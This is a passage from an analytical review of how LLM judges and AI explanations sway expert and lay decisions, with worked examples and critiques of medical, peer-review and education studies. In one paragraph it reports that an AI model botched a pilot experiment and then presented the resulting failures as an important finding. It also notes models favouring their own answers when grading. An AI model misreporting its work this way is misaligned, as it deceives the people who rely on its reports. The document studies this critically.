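The 19 may be closer to the truth. With 20 labels to consider, people can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of it. The experiment had no independent set of correct labels, so it can't distinguish useful reminders from anchoring. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that researchers who use assisted labels need some reason to believe that the model is right more often than people are. They also acknowledge that experts may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do.

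### Circular validation

Whichever explanation is right, the assisted labels are no longer a fair test of the model that influenced them. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. The score of the open model Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison, though neither model had changed. GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82 on trust in community organisations but stayed at 0.81 on hopes for life after the pandemic, where it already matched unaided people well.

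The invented table of 100 explanations shows how this could mislead a hospital. The judge passes 82 of them, including 16 that the experts fail, and fails 4 that the experts pass.

Suppose the experts see the judge's verdict first and adopt it on half of the explanations where they would have disagreed. They then pass 8 of the 16 bad explanations they would have failed, and fail 2 of the 4 good ones they would have passed.

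| | Experts score first | Experts see the verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations the experts pass | 70 | 76 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Bad explanations the judge appears to catch | 14 of 30 | 16 of 24 |
| Bad explanations it actually catches | 14 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement has risen from "moderate" to "substantial". The hospital might reasonably decide that the judge can now grade alone, but it would still pass 16 of every 30 bad explanations. Using PPI to correct the judge's pass rate with these labels wouldn't help much, because it would subtract 6 points instead of 12.

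The hospital could also reject a better judge. Suppose a second judge would match the experts' unaided verdicts on 85 explanations, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's. On the ten explanations where the experts deferred to the first judge, the second judge would usually match their original verdict and so be marked wrong. It would match the new labels on only about 78 explanations, against 90 for the first judge.

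Showing experts the same suggestions can also hide disagreement between them, which would normally be a warning. In the crowdworker experiment, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted those labels in advance.

### Experts reviewing a judge's reasons

When a model gives reasons for its score, an expert has something to check besides the number, but this may not make the model a safer judge. In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro assess 12 units of science lessons for American schools. Each model scored each unit from 0 to 3 on nine criteria and gave reasons, producing 324 scores in total. Two experts in science education then each accepted or rejected every score and every set of reasons, making 648 judgements of scores and 648 of reasons. They accepted the scores 69.6%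 of the time and the reasons 86.1% of the time.

| Model | Average score | Scores accepted | Reasons accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% | 92.1% |

About nine tenths of the gap between the experts' acceptance of scores and of reasons comes from Claude. For the other two models combined, the experts accepted 85.7% of the scores and 88.4% of the reasons, a difference of only 2.7 percentage points.

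Claude's reasons may have been better than its scores. In one lesson, pupils design a cup that keeps water warm. Claude gave it a 1 on the grounds that the lesson didn't require pupils to explain why their design worked. Gemini gave it a 3 because pupils analyse real temperature data and revise their models. Both descriptions could be accurate. The models gave different weight to the missing explanation, so an expert could accept both sets of reasons but only one of the scores.

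But reasons may also be easier to accept than scores. A set of reasons contains several claims, and a reader who finds most of them true may approve the whole set without asking whether they justify the score. The experts accepted 82% to 92% of each model's reasons, but 37% to 87% of its scores. In at least 44% of the judgements of Claude's work, an expert accepted the reasons and rejected the score.

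Claude's results are consistent with it describing lessons well but marking them too strictly, so the first explanation probably accounts for much of the gap. Separating the two explanations would take a different experiment, such as planting false statements in the reasons, or hiding the score and asking experts what score the reasons support. Under either explanation, an expert's approval of a judge's reasons is weak evidence that the score is right.

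The high acceptance of Gemini's scores is also weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. He and colleagues chose units that already had a reputation for quality, and Gemini's average implies that it gave the top mark of 3 at least 103 times out of 108. A program that always gave a 3 would have done about as well. Because the experts saw each score before judging it, anchoring may also have raised all these percentages.

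The two experts accepted similar shares of the scores, 71.9% and 67.3%, but they often accepted different ones. The kappa between them was about 0.29 for physical science, 0.47 for life science and 0.49 for earth science. For example, they disagreed about a lesson in which children build sculptures that balance on a point. One expert gave it a 3 because the children predict, test and revise. The other gave it a 1 because nothing prompts the children to use ideas such as force, and thought it could pass for arts and crafts.

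He and colleagues suggest showing teachers several models' reasons side by side, so that the teachers can see where views of good teaching differ. That could help a teacher think a lesson through, but it seems less promising as a check, because these experts were willing to accept most of the reasons from all three models.

### Writing criteria before seeing a verdict

An expert can get help without seeing a score. Dietz argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that people who correct a model's proposals tend to rubber-stamp them. People who score long answers unaided, Dietz adds, get tired, miss details and change their standards. Dietz's prototype asks the expert to list "nuggets", the information retrieval term for pieces of information that a good answer should contain or avoid.

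In Dietz's example, several systems have answered a question about the growing demand for avocados. The expert reads the answers in random order without knowing which system wrote which, highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry, and types a short note about rising crime. A language model contributes only after that, turning the note into a question, or nugget, that a judge can check. The expert can edit the wording and see which passages in the answers would match it, to check whether it is too narrow or too broad. Each nugget is labelled "must have", "should have" or "avoid". The judge then looks for the nuggets in every answer, but doesn't decide which nuggets to include.

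For the newborn girl, a physician might require the explanation to say that DiGeorge syndrome often leaves the parathyroid glands underdeveloped. An "avoid" item could be the claim that the mother's drinking caused the missing piece of chromosome. The tests with planted errors showed that people can't list every possible mistake in advance, so it helps to read real answers first and add the mistakes found in them. A new model may still make mistakes that aren't on the list.

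The machines can still influence the expert. The expert works from machine-written answers, so they may never think of a point that all the answers omit. The preview of matches could lead them to drop an important point because the judge has trouble finding it. At the end, the expert compares the ranking of systems with their own impression and can adjust the weights, so they could keep adjusting until the system they expected to win comes first. Dietz describes the design without testing it on users, so its advantage over ordinary review is plausible but unmeasured. Like the criteria in PRBench, the nuggets apply to only one question.

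### Models commenting on experts' work

When a model assesses an expert's judgement, the expert has already formed a view. The largest test of this arrangement comes from scientific peer review. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected 22,467 of 44,831 reviews for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, to receive feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

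The system sent its comments about an hour after the reviewer submitted a review. It could ask for more detail where a criticism was vague, point to a passage in the paper that answered a reviewer's question, or flag an unprofessional remark. It didn't see the reviewer's scores and was instructed not to add new criticisms. Reviewers knew that the comments came from a language model and could ignore them. The paper's authors never saw the comments. Processing each review cost about 50 cents.

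Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The other reviews selected for feedback got none, mostly because the system identified nothing to comment on. Even if nobody revised any of those, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22.4%, so selection for feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

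The effect on quality is harder to establish. Selecting a review for feedback made it 14 words longer on average. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But these reviews came from people who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, and the comparison didn't include revisions from the control group. The researchers also judged the reviews on clarity and usefulness, which a mistaken criticism can have too. The model that wrote the suggestions also counted how many were adopted, and its total was 12,222, fewer than one in five of those sent.

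Feedback had little effect on scores or acceptance rates. Reviewers changed at least one score before the authors replied in 8.1% of cases with feedback and 7.5% without. Neither the average change in scores nor the acceptance rate (32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without) differed significantly. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model's help while keeping the expert's score independent, although a system that commented on the papers' merits might well have changed the scores more.

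A model's feedback can end up in the text of a review. One reviewer had complained that a paper covered only image classification. The system offered two sample questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. If someone later used that review as an expert's explanation for training or testing a judge, the model would have written part of the reference text. Keeping the reviewer's original version avoids this.

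A model is less able to help when it compares an expert's work with its own, because models often favour their own answers, as they did in Ansari and colleagues' medical tests. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability didn't reduce this bias and could make it worse.

Tests by the research group Epoch AI, which gives models tasks from its own staff's work, suggest how such a preference could do harm. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding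 about the models. If GPT-6 Astra had graded its own report against one by a colleague who set the limit correctly, it might have marked the colleague down for missing the "finding". The person whose work is under review should at least be able to appeal to someone other than the model.

### Scoring first, and what it costs

It is safest for the expert to read the explanation and record a score with a sentence of reasons before seeing the judge's assessment. The expert can still revise the score afterwards, because the judge's assessment sometimes identifies a real error. The hospital should keep the original score for checking the judge and the revised score as the better basis for a decision about that explanation.

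The main drawback is that the judge saves the expert no time on the original score. Physicians in Croxford and colleagues' study took ten minutes per item, and at that rate 100 explanations take about 17 hours. Spending another five minutes on each of the 20 disagreements would add less than two hours. Showing the judge's verdict first might not have saved much time anyway, since suggestions made the crowdworkers no faster, though the result could differ for experts reading long documents.

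A hospital whose experts review every explanation can limit the loss of independence by hiding the judge's verdict on a random tenth of them. With 1,000 explanations, this gives 100 independent scores for checking the judge. Comparing the hidden tenth with the rest also measures anchoring. In the invented example, experts agree with the judge 80% of the time when its verdict is hidden and 90% when they can see it. With 100 and 900 explanations, that difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so the hospital would probably detect it. The change in the experts' pass rate, from 70% to 76%, is only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance.

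Experts who see the judge's verdicts every day may also learn to anticipate them, and then hiding a verdict no longer makes the score independent. Using different people for the hidden tenth would solve this, but someone has to find and pay them. The judge's agreement rate will also be lower, at 80% in the example instead of 90%, and whoever is responsible for the tool has to be willing to report the lower figure.

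## Experiments with students and lay people

Most people who read a model's explanation can't ask a panel of experts, so they must use the explanation and their own knowledge to decide whether to accept the model's answer. In several recent experiments, students and lay people made this decision about answers that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong.

### Counting misplaced trust

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A reader who sees only the answers accepts 60% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. When the answers come with explanations, the reader accepts 90% of each.

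| | Answers only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 48 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct judgements | 56 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| False trust rate | 20% | 20% |

The explanations haven't helped the reader tell right answers from wrong ones, although the reader's judgement seems to have improved by 18 points. The reader just accepts more answers, including six more wrong ones, which raises the score because the model is usually right. The false trust rate, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, shows the lack of discrimination because it stays at 20%, the same as the model's error rate.

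The false trust rate can mislead too. If the explanations had raised acceptance to 90% for right answers and 70% for wrong ones, the rate would fall to 16%, although the reader would accept 14 errors instead of 12. The rate also depends on how often the model is wrong, so it can't be compared across experiments with different models. Looking at acceptance separately for right and wrong answers is safer.

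### Eight problems, half answered wrongly

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, avoided the first problem by showing people equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that accepting every answer would do no better than guessing. They recruited high-school graduates online because they wanted readers who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

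Participants were randomly assigned to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a justification by a second model, or that model's arguments for and against the answer. For the justification, the second model was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust rate |
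|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 | 47.3% |
| One-sided justification | 74% | 58% | 16 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 21 | 41.9% |

Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Their table contradicts this, since the answer-only group has the highest false trust rate. They acknowledge the high rate in a footnote and suggest that these readers knew too little to judge an answer on its own.

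Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54% to 58% with one-sided justifications, but this rise could easily be chance. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points. The real uncertainty is larger because each person judged four of the wrong answers. The main text reports no significance tests.

The case for showing both sides is also unproven. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7 points, which is about one standard error. Detecting a true drop of that size four times out of five would take at least 180 people per group. Palod and colleagues describe showing both sides as the only format that led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. But in their figures the summaries also did both, and the full traces separated right answers from wrong ones equally well.

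The rise in acceptance of right answers is better supported. It was 14 points with one-sided justifications and 15 with full traces, about two standard errors each, so these formats probably did make people more likely to accept a right answer. The more important result, which doesn't depend on comparing groups, is that people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers whatever they saw. Even in the best group, about two in five of the answers people accepted were wrong.

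The arguments against an answer sometimes identified no actual error. For one integral that R1 had solved correctly, the second model only listed slips that somebody might make, such as forgetting to halve the result. Such a list could still be useful as a checklist. Among people who thought they could solve a problem given more time, those who saw both sides judged 64% of the answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who saw only the answer. Among people who said they couldn't solve it, those who saw the full traces did slightly better than those who saw the two-sided arguments. These subgroups are small, so the pattern is only suggestive.

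Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided justifications, which a different model had written afterwards, and for only 57% of R1's own traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they didn't, the figures were 36% and 67%. A high helpfulness rating is therefore no sign that readers judged well. These figures don't show that helpful traces mislead people, though, because the question came after the judgement, and someone who has just accepted an answer may be inclined to call its explanation helpful.

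### Medical students and explained advice

Medical students have more relevant knowledge, but explanations still drew them towards wrong answers. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 students in their clinical years at a Chinese medical school 15 questions each about which of five drugs to prescribe. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw GPT-4o's recommendation, then divided the points again. About half of them also saw GPT-4o's explanation. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time, while the students had scored 62% on similar questions without help.

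| GPT-4o's advice | Points on the right drug, no explanation | Points on the right drug, with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4 | 93.7 | +6.3 |
| Wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 | −4.9 |

Because GPT-4o was usually right, the explanations improved the students' accuracy by 3.3 points on average. If the gain when the model is right and the loss when it is wrong did not change, explanations would raise average accuracy for any model that is right more than about 44% of the time. That threshold is low, so the result is weaker evidence against explanations than the paper's term "transparency paradox" suggests. The loss matters mainly where an error does much more harm than a correct decision does good.

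Explanations had larger effects than the averages suggest on students whose first choice differed from GPT-4o's recommendation. When students first favoured the right drug and GPT-4o recommended a wrong one, they ended with 35.7 points on the right drug without an explanation and 21.3 with one. When students first favoured a wrong drug and GPT-4o recommended the right one, they ended with 74.6 points on the right drug without an explanation and 88.4 with one. The two shifts are almost equal, so the explanations seem to have made students follow the recommendation more, whether it was right or wrong.

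Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate the students believed GPT-4o was. Suppose a student first gives each of the five drugs 20 points. If the student knows only that GPT-4o is right 73% of the time, then by Bayes' rule they should raise the recommended drug to 73 points. A student who raises it to 88 is acting as if GPT-4o were right 88% of the time. When the advice was right and came with an explanation, the students' implied estimate averaged 88%, which is 15.2 percentage points above GPT-4o's real accuracy.

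Explanations accounted for 4.3 of the 15.2 points. Students who saw the same kind of correct advice without an explanation already acted as if GPT-4o were 10.9 points more accurate than it was. When the advice was wrong, explanations raised this excess from 2.8 points to 6.2. Some of the excess may not be overreliance, because an explanation can remind a student of a fact that confirms the answer, which makes it reasonable to be more than 73% sure.

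The experiment also tested a common remedy, showing uncertainty. Some students saw one recommended drug, and others saw GPT-4o's top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, explanations reduced the points students put on the right drug by 3.1 with a single recommendation and by 6.6 with probabilities. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make the harm worse, but the difference of 3.5 points is only about one standard error. Students who saw probabilities and an explanation also put slightly more points on the right drug (11.6) than students who saw a single recommendation without an explanation (10.4). Explanations seem to have removed much of the benefit of showing probabilities, without leaving students worse off than if they had never seen the probabilities.

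Khanna and colleagues propose giving explanations only when the model is confident, or mainly to less competent users. They calculated the benefits of these policies from the data they already had and didn't test them on new students.

### Explanations written to mislead

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested deliberately misleading explanations, rather than ordinary mistakes like GPT-4o's, in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. The misleading explanations often used true premises to support a false conclusion. The researchers divided 111 medical students who hadn't yet begun their main clinical training into three equal groups. Each student answered 25 questions in the style of the US licensing exam with no explanation, a correct one or a misleading one. The figures below come from a news report on the trial, Solan's *Study* (2026).

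| | No explanation | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of errors that were the option the misleading text promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (scale of 1 to 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Students who read misleading explanations got 91% of the questions wrong, and in 70% of those errors they chose the option that the text promoted. They therefore chose it for about 64% of all questions, compared with 20% in the group without explanations. For the most persuasive of these texts, 82% of students picked the promoted option, and 42% did for the weaker ones.

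Students' confidence rose by about half a point whether they read correct or misleading explanations. Those who read correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those who read misleading ones were about equally confident either way.

Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. The harm is clear, but the lack of benefit is odd. A correct explanation that named the right option should have raised the score far above 23%, as correct advice did for the students in Wuhan. Guessing among five options would give 20%. Perhaps the correct explanations described the medicine without naming an option, or the questions were so hard that beginners couldn't use the explanations. If the misleading explanations pointed to an option and the correct ones didn't, the comparison was unfair.

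Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* that the setting was also artificial, because the students were unsupervised and worked through exam questions instead of real cases. They contrast the trial with a year-long study of 372 senior students who used AI under experienced clinicians. In that study, students who used AI more tended to score higher on critical thinking later. Those scores were self-reported, so they don't show whether supervised students would catch a misleading explanation.

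Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, in a study of skin conditions, explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and lowered it by about 21% when the model was wrong.

### When readers can check the reasons

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that explanations helped people use an AI's right answers and catch its wrong ones. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the questions correctly and four wrongly. Each group of 20 students saw ChatGPT-5's answers with a different kind of support.

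| Support | Students' accuracy | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanations | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Experts' explanations | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| ChatGPT-5's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Recovery here means rejecting the wrong answer and choosing the right one. Students given ChatGPT-5's explanations failed to recover from more than half of its errors, but they were the only group whose accuracy exceeded the 60% that ChatGPT-5 scored on these questions.

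The groups were small, but the gain in accuracy is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The gain in recovery is less certain, because the paper reports an identical test result for both, which is probably a copying error. The 20-point gain in recovery is probably real too, since a simple calculation from 80 wrong answers per group puts it at about 2.7 standard errors, before allowing for repeated answers by the same student.

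*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory that can explain much of the difference between this result and the others. It argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, so showing how a model reasons or making the model easier to understand isn't enough. It adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

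Readers can check the explanation for a logic question without specialist knowledge, because the question contains everything they need. In an invented example of the same style, every surgeon on a committee voted for a proposal, and so did Dr Lee. If a model answers that Dr Lee is a surgeon, its explanation must rely on the assumption that only surgeons voted for the proposal, and a careful reader can see that this isn't stated in the question. But a reader who doesn't know what DiGeorge syndrome does to the parathyroid glands can follow every sentence in the explanation of the newborn girl's diagnosis and still not know whether the hormone will be low.

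The same researchers' work with visual puzzles fits this theory. Students had to choose the picture that completed a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students got 37% of the puzzles right alone, 50% after seeing a model's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation or a map of the parts of the picture that influenced the answer. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation or map. In a larger experiment, students who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 16% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups weren't quite significant. To check a verbal account of a visual pattern, the reader has to turn the words back into shapes, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle.

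But checkable questions alone aren't enough. The experts' explanations of the same logic questions helped much less. Students rated the clarity of these explanations 3.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for ChatGPT-5's.

The form of ChatGPT-5's explanations may also have mattered. The prompt asked for a sentence or two on every answer option, restating it and relating it to the question, so a student who doubted ChatGPT-5's choice could read about the alternatives. Such explanations are closer to arguments for and against than to a one-sided justification, which may be why students found the right option more often after a wrong answer. Nobody tested the students' English proficiency, so some may have found the English difficult, and the restatements may have helped them.

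Cohen and colleagues changed the task, the model and the style of explanation between the puzzles and the logic questions, so they can't say which change caused the difference in results. A direct test of Fok and Weld's theory would keep the questions and answers fixed and change only how easily readers could check the reasons.

Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome, where accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake, and judging it by the reader's strategy. By the second standard, a reader can sensibly follow a model that is right more often than they are, even when it turns out to be wrong. The students in Wuhan, who were right 62% of the time without help, could reasonably defer to a model that was right 73% of the time. Acceptance of wrong answers and the false trust rate are both based on outcomes, so neither shows whether the reader could have known better.

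However, someone who always defers to the model can never beat it. The best of the four groups in Wuhan put an average of 72.1 points on the right drug, slightly below GPT-4o's accuracy of 73.4%. People and a model did do better together on the law-school questions and in one medical trial. According to *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model's help made more accurate diagnoses than either unaided students or the model alone. That trial tested the model's help as a whole, so the gain can't be attributed to explanations in particular.

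### Confidence and its sources

Readers who can't check an answer could still use it well if they knew how likely it was to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence. They used expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and measures the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups. For example, if a reader is 90% sure of 50 answers and 35 of them are right, the gap for that group is 20 points.

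People who read the models' standard explanations had much larger calibration errors than the models did, on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because the readers were overconfident. The explanations therefore left out useful information that the models had about which answers were doubtful.

Displaying a model's probabilities can help people only if the probabilities match how often the model is right. In the law-school experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw the probabilities did no better than students who saw only the answers. A hospital would have to compare its model's probabilities with expert-checked answers before showing the probabilities to anyone.

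Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality Without Usefulness* that well-written explanations raise readers' confidence without improving their decisions, but the readers were language models standing in for non-experts. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made all 2,730 judgements. They had also written the explanations, which described why a separate program forecast a certain electricity use for a French household each week.

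On four of the five tasks, explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy. In one of these four, the models estimated how far off each forecast was, and were right 45% of the time without an explanation, 48% with the matching explanation and 46% with an explanation written for a different week. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the matching one and 3.90 with the irrelevant one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence, but the increase with the irrelevant text was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051).

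The remaining task gave a clearer result. The researchers corrupted some of the household's past figures to make the forecasts based on them unreliable. Without explanations, the two models called 70% of these bad forecasts and 95% of the sound ones reliable. With explanations, they called 85% and 98% reliable. In an equal mix of good and bad forecasts, the false trust rate would rise from 42% to 46%. The explanations described the corrupted figures as if they made sense, and the readers were less likely to notice that something was wrong.

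This is weak evidence of how people would react, but it matters for model judges because reading a persuasive explanation may make them worse at spotting a wrong answer. A hospital can test for this by having its judge assess the same answers with and without their explanations, using a sample with many known errors.

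## Experiments with practising experts

Many of the students and lay people in these experiments lacked the knowledge to check an explanation. Experts know more, so they might use the same explanation to find a model's mistakes. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports parallel experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

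Each person judged 12 photographs of skin, and an image-recognition program made a prediction for each one. One group saw only the prediction and the program's confidence. Three other groups also saw either a heat map of the areas that influenced the program, similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a separate OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the explanations after the program had made its prediction. Some participants gave a diagnosis before they saw the prediction, and others saw the prediction first.

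### Lay people and moles

The lay people decided whether each photograph showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They were right 69.7% of the time without help and 75.8% with it. The program was right on exactly 10 of each person's 12 photographs. The table shows how much each form of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Help | Program right | Program wrong | Overall |
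|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The last row shows the result that Columbia DBMI reported for the prediction and explanation together. Adding the explanation to the prediction raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the program was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the program was wrong. That drop was statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.035). On these figures, explanations raise average accuracy if the program is right more than about 58% of the time.

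The losses are larger than the gains partly because more people disagree with the program when it is wrong. If unaided people are right about 70% of the time, whether or not the program is, then 30% disagree with it when it is right and can gain by switching to its answer, while 70% disagree with it when it is wrong and can lose by switching. On that assumption, when people saw only the prediction, about 29% of those who disagreed with it switched when it was right, and 21% when it was wrong. With a written explanation, the figures were 45% and 30%. People therefore had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but the explanation made them about one and a half times as likely to switch in both cases.

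The misleading explanations rarely contained made-up details. In one case the program misclassified an irregular but benign mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Such asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, so a reader who checked the explanation against the photograph could easily have found support for the wrong answer.

Xu and colleagues also report that lay people trusted written explanations even when their quality was low. The expert scores behind this finding were uncertain. Three dermatologists rated every explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness and for how much it would help a diagnosis. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for helpfulness. If these values are treated as correlations, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three dermatologists a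 reliability of only about two thirds. Xu and colleagues called an explanation high-quality if both averages were at least 3, so some explanations near this cutoff were probably misclassified, which would make lay people look less sensitive to quality than they were.

### What the physicians resisted

The physicians had a harder task, which was to type in up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, without the patient's history. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7. The difference of 8.1 points could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 in favour of the explanation.

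Wrong predictions, whatever their form, barely changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu, quoted in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), says this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the program against it, while lay people may use the explanation to form an opinion.

That may be true, but the accuracy figures are poor evidence for it. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time can't lose 21 percentage points of accuracy. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the program's different wrong diagnosis has relied on a bad prediction, but still scores zero on that case. A better measure would be how often physicians adopted the program's wrong diagnosis.

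The physicians also resisted much of the program's good advice. The program was right in about 79% of their cases, but with its help their first diagnosis was right in only about 33%. The right diagnosis was among their three diagnoses in about 60%. Many apparently added the program's suggestion to the list but ranked their own idea above it. This caution limits the harm from the program's errors, but it also discards much of the benefit, so it isn't calibrated trust.

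A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more useful. Xu and colleagues classed people as deferential if they were right only when the program was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential people was about 7 points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). But someone who knows little about skin disease will also be wrong whenever the program is, without deferring to it. The definition therefore partly selects people who know less, which also affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before they got help (65.8% against 72.5%).

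Written explanations did have one apparent benefit for physicians, which was helping them know when they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 for those who had explanations and 0.08 for those without any help. This is the study's clearest sign of such a benefit for experts, but only about 38 physicians saw explanations, so the true correlation could be a good deal lower.

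### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

Radiologists in another experiment did better with explanations than without them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group of 24 had no help from a model, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

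| GPT-4's advice | Radiologists | Gain over no help, in points (95% interval) | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 24 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five, with short reasons | 30 | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis, step-by-step reasons | 23 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30% |

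For the ranked list, the last two columns refer to the top-ranked diagnosis. The ranges in the last column cover wrong diagnoses, whether the explanation was correct or incorrect.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasons followed its wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw a bare diagnosis. The last column therefore doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the steps helped radiologists to recognise and correct GPT-4's errors. The steps do seem to have made radiologists somewhat more willing to accept right diagnoses, which they followed 91% to 94% of the time with the steps and 81% to 90% of the time with a bare diagnosis. They followed right diagnoses just as often when the steps contained errors as when they didn't, so many may not have been checking the steps closely.

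The step-by-step advice was also right more often. It gave the right diagnosis in 16 of 20 cases, compared with 15 for the plain prompt and 13 for the top diagnosis in the ranked list. Radiologists followed right step-by-step advice more than 90% of the time, and they must have been right in fewer than about 36% of the cases where it was wrong, because GPT-4 alone outperformed every group. By a rough calculation, one more right diagnosis in 20 would then add about 3 to 4.5 points, around half of the 7.2-point advantage of the steps over a bare diagnosis. Three more would add about 8 to 14 points, which could account for most or all of the 9.7-point advantage over the list.

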